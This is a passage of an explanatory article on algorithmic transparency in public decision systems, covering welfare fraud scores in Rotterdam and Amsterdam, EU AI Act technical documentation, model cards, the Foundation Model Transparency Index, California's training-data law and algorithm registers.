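# Algorithmic transparency through documentation, open code, testing and formal verification

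## What there is to disclose, and who needs to know it

Algorithmic transparency is the disclosure of how a computer system helps make decisions about people, so that others can check those decisions and object to them. Public authorities use such systems to assess benefit claims, pick tax returns for inspection and sort visa applications. Companies use them to rank job applicants and price loans. An affected person, someone the system helps make decisions about, may never have used it and often does not know it exists.

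Demands for algorithmic transparency go back at least to the web search engines of around 2000, but the term came later. In *State of the Evidence*, Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido (2023) trace it to a 2012 paper on Klout, a commercial score of people's influence online, and also find it in the historian Eden Medina's work on Cybersyn, a Chilean computing project of the 1970s. Nicholas Diakopoulos and Michael Koliska are often credited with coining the term, but their role was more in spreading it. After focus groups with experts from American newsrooms and universities, they defined it as the disclosure of information about algorithms to allow "monitoring, checking, criticism, or intervention by interested parties". Much of the difficulty lies in the phrase "interested parties", since it covers claimants, courts and newspapers, which all want different things.

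There are four main ways to make such a system transparent. Its makers can document its purpose, design, data and known limits. They can also release its code. People inside or outside the organisation can test the system by running cases through it and counting the results. For some properties, an expert can prove mathematically that the system meets an exact specification for every input in a stated range. This is called formal verification.

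### The parts of a decision system

A decision system is everything that produces the decision, including the staff who act on the computer's output. For example, a hypothetical city benefits office handles 20,000 claims a year. Its input data are the claimant's answers on the form and municipal records of income, household and address. The office applies written rules to decide eligibility, such as a rule that savings above a fixed limit end the entitlement. Someone drafted each rule, and a programmer entered it into the computer.

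A separate program, a learned model, then scores every claim for how likely it is to be wrong. Its scores depend on weights, which are numbers that a computer fitted to the records of past investigations, rather than on a rule that someone wrote. The office sets a cut-off so that 2,000 claims a year score above it. Human investigators look for fraud in those claims and decide what happens next.

Suppose that in truth 1,000 of the 20,000 claims are wrong, and that 400 of these are among the 2,000.

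| | Investigated | Not investigated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is wrong | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Claim is correct | 1,600 | 17,400 | 19,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

The office learns only what its investigators find, so it never sees this whole table. The 600 wrong claims that scored below the cut-off go through unnoticed.

Real systems have the same parts. In 2023 Amsterdam piloted one called Smart Check, which used municipal records of addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims, according to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the city's code and documents, a learned model turned 15 characteristics of each welfare application into a risk score, and every application that scored above 0.56 was flagged and sent to an investigator. The investigator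 could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. No application was rejected because of the flag alone.

Rotterdam was another deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make decisions about people. The consultancy Accenture helped build the city's model, so Accenture was at least part of the provider, the party that builds or supplies a system. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective impressions, and that officials ranked every welfare recipient in the city by the resulting score. The cut-off was the top 10 percent of the ranking, and the city investigated about 1,000 people a year from the top of the list.

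With a fixed cut-off score, the number of people under investigation rises and falls with the applications that come in. Ranking applicants keeps that number steady, but a person can cross the line because other people's scores changed. In Amsterdam's pilot, the model flagged too many people, and Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off of 0.56 was simply too low. If so, the city could have fixed the problem by changing that one number, which a disclosure can omit even when it describes the model in detail.

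### Why the source code may reveal little

Source code is the human-readable instructions of a program. If people wrote the program's rules, a reader can find them in the code, such as a rule about savings. This is why campaigners in Spain took their case to the Supreme Court to obtain the code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether people are entitled to an electricity discount.

A learned model is different, because its code is closer to a recipe. Suppose that the benefits office used only two inputs:

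score = *a* × (house moves in two years) + *b* × (missed appointments)

The code contains this formula and an instruction to fetch *a* and *b* from a separate file. Suppose one claimant has moved three times and missed no appointments, while another has never moved and has missed three. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.05, the first scores 0.60 and the second 0.15, and with a cut-off of 0.5 the investigator visits the first. Swapping the two weights sends the investigator to the second instead, without any change to the source code.

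The city of Rotterdam gave reporters source code, a list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook for its data scientists, but not the file holding the fitted model. The Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the reporters' own account, explains that without this file they could not tell how the model scored different groups or how a variable such as gender affected the score. Once they had it, they could score a dataset with everyone set to male, then with everyone set to female, and compare the results. Lighthouse Reports found that, all else equal, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged.

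The weights come in turn from the training data, the past cases to which the computer fitted them. "Discriminatory algorithmic decisions are hardly hard-coded", as Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, put it, drawing on earlier work; they can emerge during learning, where a review of the code does not find them. Amsterdam supplied something close to an experiment on this point. Its first model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with Western nationality. The city then changed how heavily different past cases counted in training, and the gap all but vanished. (In the live pilot new gaps opened, several of them in the opposite direction, and in November 2023 the city shelved the system.)

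The code still has some value. Rotterdam's code included a script for checking whether people of a given gender, age or district were over-represented among the high scores. The city confirmed that it had never used the script.

### Five questions, and who asks them

What counts as a good disclosure depends on what somebody wants to find out. Most of it comes down to five questions.

| Question | Who asks it most | What an answer requires in the benefits office |
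|---|---|---|
| What is the rule? | Journalists and the public; advisers who prepare many claims | The eligibility rules, the inputs to the score, the weights and the cut-off |
| Was it followed in my case? | The affected person's lawyer; a court | The claimant's data as the office held them, and the version of the rules and model in use that day |
| Why did I get this result? | The affected person and their adviser | The facts that decided this claim, and which different fact would have changed the outcome |
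| Does it treat groups differently? | Regulators, auditors, journalists | Results and errors, counted separately for each group |
| How often is it wrong? | Regulators and auditors; the public; a lawyer who disputes a flag | Investigators' findings, plus a check on claims that nobody flagged |

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on what laypeople ask without prompting. In the study, 24 people, among them job-seekers, employment counsellors, pensioners and care workers, questioned a researcher about one of two systems before voting on whether to adopt it. Those who heard about a program predicting job prospects asked which characteristics it considered and how it weighed them. Across both systems, people raised errors, limitations and reliability 51 times. Only a handful of questions concerned how the system would handle a particular case,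 though no participant had yet received a decision. Participants also asked 18 times what the system was for, and sometimes who was responsible for it. These are fair questions that the five leave out, and people who saw high risks in a system cared about its purpose most.

The public often gets a very thin answer to the question "what is the rule?" The Dutch government's algorithm register, a public list of the decision systems that authorities use, includes Rotterdam's model under the title *reexamining benefit recipients*. The entry gives the model's purpose and its dates of use, January 2017 to February 2022. The field for an impact assessment is empty, although the city had given the reporters a privacy impact assessment.

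Showing that a rule was followed in a particular case takes different evidence from showing what the rule is. An office could publish its rules in full and still run last year's version or make an exception for someone. Publication is not strictly necessary, since Joshua Kroll and co-authors have proposed ways to prove that an authority applied one fixed rule to everyone without revealing the rule.

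Canada's visa service shows that a system can satisfy experts and still leave applicants guessing. The immigration department sorts visitor visa applications with a decision tree, a model that works through a series of simple questions. Official peer reviewers praised its transparency, and the department itself assessed the process as not difficult to interpret. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. One post described a traveller with a four-hour layover who had declared 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stop, was refused for insufficient funds, and could not work out how much would have been enough. Reddit users are not a representative sample of applicants, and only about 5 percent of the posts concerned visitor visas. Publishing the whole tree would not have explained the traveller's refusal, because officers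 make all the refusals and the software only approves eligibility or sorts the queue.

The remaining two questions each have more than one numerical answer. In the benefits office, investigators pursue 1,600 of the 19,000 correct claims, so the false positive rate, the share of people who did nothing wrong but are flagged anyway, is 8.4 percent. But those 1,600 people make up 80 percent of the 2,000 under investigation. An office would rather publish the 8.4 percent figure, even though someone who has just received a letter from an investigator would learn more from the 80 percent figure.

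A statement that a model "treats groups equally" means little unless it specifies which error rate it compares, because different rates can favor different groups. Among Amsterdam applicants who did not warrant investigation, the city's first model flagged 43.88 percent of those without Dutch citizenship and 25.86 percent of those with it. Among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 33.33 percent of those without Dutch citizenship and 39.60 percent of those with it.

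### Why outsiders cannot see in

In a 2016 paper that Valderrama and colleagues summarise, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity. An organisation may keep the system secret on purpose. Outsiders may lack the technical skill to read what they get. Or the system may be so large and complex that people cannot follow it, whatever their training.

The Rotterdam reporters encountered all three. The city withheld the model file for about a year, arguing that fraudsters would use it to game the system. The reporters replied that the most influential input was age, which nobody can change. According to the Pulitzer Center account, the chairwoman at the appeal hearing asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. When the file arrived, it contained 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each. There were far too many combinations of inputs to test them all, so the reporters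 built typical profiles from interviews with welfare recipients and tested those. According to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after its deployment.

A right of access addresses secrecy, but not lack of skill or complexity. Readers who lack the skill to understand what is disclosed need a plain-language explanation or an expert to help them. Complexity is partly a choice made at the start. The Canadian department's reviewers suggested trying more elaborate models, but the department kept the decision tree because it could explain that model.

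### Transparency and accountability

Transparency means that people can get the information. Much of this literature uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, under which those responsible must explain and justify their conduct to some forum and face consequences if they did wrong. The benefits office could announce every January that it had investigated 1,600 people with correct claims, and continue as before. That would make it transparent, but not accountable unless a court, a council or an ombudsman could make it change course or compensate someone.

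Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* makes the fullest case against confusing the two, setting out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. Exposure achieves little against an organisation powerful enough to ignore it. A discloser can bury the important page under thousands of others. Openness also leaves the individual to find the material, understand it and act on it. Disclosure shows a system only at one moment. Rotterdam, for example, retrained its model every year, and about 30 percent of the variables changed between the first version and the last. More fundamentally, they argue that a system consists of code, data, staff and institutions working together, so looking inside one component cannot show how the whole behaves.

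The researcher danah boyd (2016) had put the objection more bluntly in *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, arguing that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope". The example was Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered a widely used piece of open software in 2011. Anyone could read the code and experts worked with it constantly, yet the flaw went unnoticed until 2014. This is good evidence that publishing code does not guarantee scrutiny, but weaker evidence against publishing it, since the flaw did come to light. Kemper and Kolkman draw the more useful lesson that disclosure works only where there is a critical audience, meaning people with the interest and the ability to examine what is disclosed.

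The reply is that accountability requires information. Discussion of an opaque system "can hardly get started", according to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* (de Laat, 2017), and probing it from outside is laborious and yields little. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a 2026 study of algorithm registers, likewise treats transparency as a means for people to identify violations of their rights and bring them before a legitimate forum. In Rotterdam, an alderman had declared that there was no bias in the model's input or output, and outsiders could not refute this until they had the model. But the reply proves only that information is necessary. Rotterdam had put the model on hold in mid-2021, well before the reporters published, after its own checks found bias it could not remove.

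De Laat would give only oversight bodies full access, because wider release could expose personal data, help people game the system and hurt companies' competitive position. Whether this is enough depends on how thoroughly those bodies investigate. Rotterdam's Court of Audit had examined the model's variables and warned that the one for fluency in Dutch could lead to discrimination. Reporters who had the model file measured the effect and found that people who struggled with Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well.

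## Writing the technical documentation

Technical documentation is the provider's written account of a system's purpose, design, data, testing and limits, and an oversight body usually begins with it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that bases duties on how risky a use of AI is, will require this documentation for "high-risk" systems. Those include systems for hiring, education, credit and access to public benefits, so the benefits office's score would almost certainly be high-risk.

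### What goes into the file

Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what the technical documentation must contain, and anyone inside or outside the EU can use the list as a template. Providers have some freedom because they must include each item only "as applicable" to their system.

The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* begins with the system's intended purpose, the provider's name, the version and how it relates to earlier versions, and the instructions for use that go to the deployer. An office may retrain its model every year, as Rotterdam did, and without version numbers and dates nobody can later tell which version prompted a particular letter from an investigator.

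The provider must next describe the system's general logic, meaning how it gets from its inputs to its output. For the benefits office, that is the path from the eligibility rules, through the score and the cut-off, to the investigators. The provider must also describe "the relevance of the different parameters". For a learned model, this should at least include which inputs raise the score and by how much, though the annex does not expressly require the weights.

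The provider then sets out its key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system will be used on. Suppose the office's designers counted missed appointments because they took them as a sign of evasion. If the documentation states this assumption, a doctor or welfare adviser can object that illness also causes missed appointments. The provider should also record trade-offs. If it chose a simple model because it could explain how the model works, as Canada's visa department did, it should state what it gave up.

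Providers can most easily go wrong when they state what the system is designed to optimise for. The benefits office wants to find wrong claims, but its training data record only what investigators concluded about the claims they looked at. The model therefore learns to predict whether an investigator recorded an error. If investigators used to search one neighbourhood harder than the others, the model will give that neighbourhood higher scores, and a provider who writes "optimised to detect fraud" hides the reason for those scores.

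Architecture is how the software components feed into each other. For the office, this includes which municipal database supplies the address, how often that database is updated, and whether the eligibility rules run before or after the score is calculated. If the address register lags by a month, everyone who moved in the past month gets a wrong score, even though the model works as designed.

The provider describes where the training data came from, how it selected, labelled and cleaned them, and their scope and main characteristics. For human oversight, it assesses what staff need to supervise the system and interpret its output, since an investigator who sees only an output of "0.60" can do little except accept or ignore it. The annex also requires the testing procedures, the test data, the measures of accuracy and possible discrimination, and all test reports, "dated and signed by the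 responsible persons", so an auditor knows whom to question.

The rest of the list covers known limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, risk management, changes over the system's life, the technical standards the provider followed, its formal declaration that the system complies with EU law, and its plan for monitoring the system after release.

### A vague entry and a usable one

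Here is how the benefits office might describe its score if it wanted to give nothing away:

> The office uses an advanced and fair AI model to help staff prioritise claims for review. The model considers a range of relevant factors and learned from high-quality historical data. It is 89 percent accurate, and we test it regularly for bias. A human always makes the final decision.

The usable version below keeps the simplified score with two inputs. All the figures are invented.

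| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, in use since 1 January 2025. Version 3.0 had a cut-off of 0.45. |
| Purpose | To choose claims for investigation. Written rules, not the score, decide eligibility. |
| Logic | Score = 0.2 × house moves in two years + 0.05 × missed appointments. Every claim above 0.5 goes to an investigator. |
| What it predicts | Whether an investigator will record an error in the claim. Errors include honest mistakes. |
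| Assumption | People who move often are more likely to have outdated details on file. We have not checked whether this holds for people in temporary housing. |
| Training data | 9,000 investigations closed between 2019 and 2023. Investigators chose most of them because of tips or suspicions, so they do not represent all claimants. |
| Results, 2025 | The score flagged 2,000 of 20,000 claims. Investigators found 400 wrong and 1,600 correct. They also checked 500 unflagged claims at random and found 17 wrong. |
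| Groups, 2025 | People in temporary housing: 300 flagged, of whom 270 had correct claims (90 percent). Everyone else: 1,700 flagged, of whom 1,330 had correct claims (78 percent). |
| Oversight | The investigator sees the score and both inputs, and can close a case without contacting the claimant. Investigators did so in 140 of the 2,000 cases. |
| Test report | 12 January 2026, signed by the head of data analysis, attached. |

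Every factual statement in the vague version could be true, including the accuracy figure. The score correctly flags 400 wrong claims and leaves 17,400 correct claims unflagged, so it is right about 17,800 of 20,000 claims, or 89 percent. But a system that flagged nobody would be right about all 19,000 correct claims, and so 95 percent accurate. Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a system finds something rare. A separate point in Annex IV requires the provider to explain why its performance measures suit the system, and an office that took this requirement seriously would drop the 89 percent figure.

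The usable version gives counts instead. The random check is the most valuable part of the table because it covers the claims that the score did not flag. It found 17 wrong claims in a sample of 500, which suggests about 600 among all 18,000 unflagged claims, although with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be between about 400 and 1,000.

The gap that the office admitted in its assumption also matters. People in temporary housing may move because the city moves them, and the line on groups shows that the score is wrong about them more often than about others. A reader can connect these facts only because the office recorded both. The office also replaced "A human always makes the final decision" with a number, 140, which lets an auditor ask whether investigators exercise judgment or just work through the list.

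An office might reasonably hesitate to publish the formula, since people could start attending appointments just to lower their scores. But this concern doesn't justify leaving the formula out of a file that only the authorities will read.

### Who may read the file, and from when

The authorities are the intended readers of the technical documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must write this file before the system goes on the market or into service and keep it up to date. The file must give national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that governments authorise to check products) the information they need to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Article 11 gives no access to affected people, their lawyers or journalists. It also does not name the deployer as a reader, though the deployer gets the instructions for use. A city that builds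 its own model is both provider and deployer, so it writes and holds the file.

Affected people can get information about a system in other ways, such as through algorithm registers and rights to an explanation, which rest on separate duties. The provider writes the technical documentation for inspectors, "to demonstrate" that the system complies, so inspectors should read it as a one-sided argument for compliance, even where every fact in it is correct.

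Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), this option now extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a yearly turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Many firms that sell software to cities could qualify.

These duties do not yet bind providers of high-risk systems. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to prove compliance were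 not ready.

Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. Systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Orrick mentions this deadline beside the rule on older systems, while Cooley lists it as the deadline for public-sector systems in general. A city buying a new system should plan for the earlier date. On either reading, a city already using a fraud score could go without an Annex IV file for more than three and a half years from now.

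### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Years before the Act, researchers had proposed shorter documents that developers could publish voluntarily. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where even cheap components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others followed in 2019 with model cards, whose main innovation was to report a model's performance separately for different groups and conditions instead of as one overall figure. System cards came a few years later, when companies such as Meta and OpenAI wanted to describe a whole product, including the filters and usage rules around a model.

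| Document | Main fields | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how someone collected the data; what they contain; cleaning and labelling; suitable uses; maintenance | The 9,000 past investigations |
| Model card | Model details; intended use; relevant groups; performance measures; test and training data; results by group; ethical concerns; caveats | The score |
| System card | No fixed list; usually capabilities, risks, test results and safeguards | The score, the eligibility rules, the cut-off and the investigators |

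Datasheets, model cards and system cards are all in use. Annex IV calls for "datasheets" by name in its item on training data. Model cards are common on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and large AI companies publish model cards or system cards with their main releases. For affected people, the system card is the most promising of the three because it covers more than the model, but it is also the least standardised, so a company can call almost anything a system card.

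The largest early study of how well developers complete model cards, by Weixin Liang and colleagues in 2024, covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and neglected those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact. The findings are now dated, and many of the cards came from hobbyists and students who had no obligation to document their models, but the study still shows which sections people skip when documentation is voluntary.

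### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best recent evidence concerns large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The index does not include benefit scores, but the developers have money, lawyers and technical writers, so it shows what providers disclose when they are able to.

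The Index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each for one piece of information a company might make public: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use. The team approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents. Two team members then separately scored each company on each indicator, and they agreed 89.4 percent of the time. Finally, the companies could respond, which raised the average score by almost 10 points. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into dealing with the Index.

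The mean score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 mean of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history. The image generator Midjourney and Elon Musk's company xAI came last with 14 each.

The scores of 58 and 40 are based on different sets of indicators, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive, although the headline of Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the team, gives that impression. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by altering, splitting or merging older ones. Several became stricter. For example, companies could once earn a point for any clear description of what their model can do, even "text generation", but now they must list the abilities for which they specifically trained it.

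The set of companies also changed, with DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI as newcomers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, lists scores of 32 for DeepSeek and 26 for Alibaba, the two Chinese newcomers. Without the four newcomers, the mean would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline is still real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used in training in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report, and Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 percent. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare two years on the new indicators.

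The kind of information that companies leave out is more informative than the average. The table shows how many of the 13 met each standard.

| | Lists them | Publishes test results | Publishes what others need to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 8 | 3 | 0 |

Nearly every company published results on what its model can do, which help to sell it. Most also listed risks and safeguards, but far fewer published results on them. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits if they report risks. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, did not disclose even basic facts such as the model's size, although many of the six publish model cards or technical reports. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the test questions can score well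 without having the skill being tested.

The Index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether that information is true. It can even award a point to a company for admitting that it doesn't know something, for example when the company names the cloud provider that holds its energy figures. For the six companies that sent no report, the team also ran an AI agent over the same kinds of sources. The agent found information that the human researchers had overlooked for an average of 13 indicators per company. A claimant's adviser with only an afternoon to search will overlook more than the researchers did.

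### Laws on training data

Training data is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. They scored an average of 15 percent on disclosing its basic properties, such as size and languages. Lawmakers in the EU and California have responded by requiring developers to publish information about it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This summary is separate from the data description that goes to the authorities under Annex IV.

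California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers generative AI systems (those that produce text, images, video or audio) made available to Californians since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether they were bought or licensed, when the data was collected, and whether the developer used synthetic data, which is computer-generated to resemble real data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, includes state and local agencies in its definition of developers. A Californian city that built a chatbot for benefit claimants would therefore have to publish a summary. It would not have to publish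 one for a system that only gives claimants a numerical fraud score, even though the score could do them far more harm.

It is uncertain how much detail the law requires. The legal publisher Conventus Law notes that "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" might or might not be enough. According to the law firm ECJ, an earlier draft required a description of each dataset, and legislators weakened this requirement partly because a company's selection of datasets may itself be a trade secret. The summaries companies have posted are correspondingly broad. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that OpenAI's summary covers its systems together and names groups of sources such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers. An illustrator could not tell from such a summary whether a particular drawing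 was in the data.

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025 to stop the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment to the US Constitution, that the law is too vague, and that disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets. California replies that these are ordinary factual statements about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from, and that xAI has not identified a single specific secret it would have to reveal. In early March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

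xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November 2026. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so the duty remains in force. Its ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the reasoning could reach much further. Under the strict test that xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' worry that few disclosure laws of any kind would survive this. The lower court used an intermediate test. California's supporters, among them the Knight Institute in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), ask for a more relaxed one.

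xAI's trade-secret argument is weak if broad categories satisfy the law, because rivals will learn little from them. The argument is stronger if the law requires real detail, but the summaries would then also be worth reading. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) describes a brief in which researchers and two organisations argue that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and overlap with test questions. They are right, but their case for the law also depends on how much detail it requires, since a one-page list of source types can conceal the same things just as well.

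### How documentation goes wrong

Omissions are easiest to spot when a form has fixed fields, such as the impact assessment field left empty in Rotterdam's register entry. The same gap would go unnoticed in an 80-page technical report written as continuous text. This is a good reason to organize documentation under the headings of Annex IV, in order, and to write "not done" where something was not done. A reader who receives free text can go through the annex and tick off each item the text covers.

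Documentation can also be late or out of date. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 well after the model itself, and British lawmakers asked about its public commitment to release such documents. Six of the 13 companies in the Index, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a business that builds on their models may struggle to tell which version a document describes. Article 11 requires providers to keep the file current, but someone disputing a decision may need an earlier one. A claimant whom the office flagged in 2024, for example, needs the file for version 3.0, which had a lower cut-off of 0.45. Annex IV requires a description of relevant changes, but an office should also keep every superseded version in full, with the dates it was in use.

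The most troublesome failure is reporting an intention as a fact, because it often looks like a complete answer. Google's account of how it releases models describes an approach that "may start with testing internally", with wider release in stages "as appropriate". Wan and colleagues quote this as an example of a company disclosing its release stages, but it would be true even of a model that skipped most of them. Rotterdam could truthfully have written that its system "includes tools for monitoring bias", even though it never used the script. Words such as "may", "aims to", "is designed to" and "includes tools for" deserve a follow-up question about when someone last did this and what they found.

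### What a reader can learn about decisions

A complete and honest Annex IV file would give the rule's purpose, its inputs, roughly how much each input counts, the outcome the model learned to predict, and error rates, including rates for particular groups. But the error rates are the provider's own figures, often from tests on data that the provider chose, and an inspector cannot confirm them without access to the system. They may also describe a different population from the one the system is used on. For example, a company that developed its score on claims from one city cannot know how often it will be wrong in another.

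The provider writes the technical documentation, so the cut-off may be missing if the provider supplies only the score and each city sets its own cut-off. The documentation may also omit what investigators do afterwards. Annex IV covers the oversight measures that a system needs, but only the office using the system can document whether its staff have time to apply them.

The technical file contains nothing about individual decisions. Suppose a claimant has moved twice in two years and missed no appointments. Her score should be 0.40, well below the cut-off, but the address register has counted one move twice, so she scores 0.60 and an investigator visits her home. The documentation is accurate, the formula is correct and the tests are in order, but her own record contains a mistake. If her lawyer can get hold of the documentation entry, it will show which two numbers to ask for.

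## Telling affected people what they need to know

The claimant whose house move was recorded twice in the address register cannot correct the mistake until she knows that she was selected because of a score, that house moves raise the score, and that the office has three moves on file for her. In some countries she could learn from a public register that the score exists. To find out about the three moves, she has to use her rights of access, unless the office tells her first.

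### What algorithm registers contain

Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first algorithm registers in September 2020. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI had counted 69 active ones worldwide, as Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) report in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

The United Kingdom has had a common template, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, since 2021. A record opens with a short description of the tool and a contact address. A longer part covers who is responsible, how the tool feeds into decisions, what data it uses and what risks officials identified. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, by policy rather than statute. Local councils, which run some benefits, can choose whether to file. In January 2025 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records.

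The Dutch national register followed in December 2022. Its template has sections for general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata, but no separate field for training data. The benefits office could write "municipal records of addresses and appointments" under "data" without mentioning that its model learned from investigations that mostly began with tips. A rival template from Eurocities, a network of cities, requires an entry on training data and has an optional field on bias, though cities use the template voluntarily. Neither template has a place to attach a model card or datasheet.

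Peljto and colleagues cite research by Nieuwenhuizen, who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had entered nothing in the register and that only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Authorities also choose what to leave out. The early Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and omitted welfare fraud detection. The EU's planned database of high-risk systems will have a non-public section for policing, migration, asylum and border control.

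An office may even argue that its system is not AI. According to Peljto and colleagues, non-binding European Commission guidelines from 2025 give linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the AI Act's definition of AI. The benefits office's formula, a weighted sum of two inputs, closely resembles a linear regression. Its use would make it high-risk under the Act, but only if it counts as AI. A register that covers all decision systems avoids this dispute.

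Germany has no national register. Peljto and colleagues turned the goals of a 2025 proposal for one into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms, using only publicly visible information. They marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible to check from outside. The platform closer to a public register is the federal government's *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), where authorities list systems voluntarily. In May 2026 it had 320 entries, but only 115 described active systems. Entries generally covered basics such as the purpose and the responsible body. They gave a risk class but not the assessment behind it, and the fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed.

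The other platform, *Plattform Lernende Systeme*, listed 1,305 projects and published nothing on their risks. It exists to promote research and industry, so the checklist is a rather unfair test of it. The checklists also give every item equal weight, so a missing logo counts as much as a missing fundamental rights assessment. Neither platform has a channel for reporting a problem with a particular entry, which is the more useful finding for an affected person.

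### How far one entry takes a reader

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, a TU Delft study, examines a single register entry from an unnamed Dutch city. The entry describes Avola, a program that caseworkers use to check whether people qualify for welfare. Avola applies written rules and has no learned model. The eight participants were four city employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. After interviews and a first workshop, six of them each marked what was missing or unclear on a poster-sized map of the system, drawn mainly from the register. The researchers merged the six maps and used a method from safety engineering to trace how a claimant could be harmed.

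According to the entry, the city had completed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but the entry did not include the findings of either. Civil society staff asked who had taken part and whether the assessments covered the current version. They also could not tell what happens to a complaint. The researchers learned in an interview that it goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. An ombudsman employee said that the register gives "the illusion of explanatory power".

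The city then let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment itself. In the section for error measures, officials had written that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". So neither the city nor a claimant can show how often Avola is wrong.

The study involved only eight people and one register entry, which is a small basis for judging registers in general. No claimant took part, and the paths to harm are scenarios that the researchers constructed. But the finding fits Nieuwenhuizen's study, in which Dutch watchdogs also found the entries of limited use. Nieuwenhuizen did find that filling in an entry helped inside the authorities, because it made civil servants ask whether a system was justified and what its legal basis was. Registers probably work best when officials write them for advisers, journalists and ombudsmen, and inform claimants separately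 by letter.

### The right to ask

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. That copy could be enough for our claimant, provided she knows that house moves matter. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

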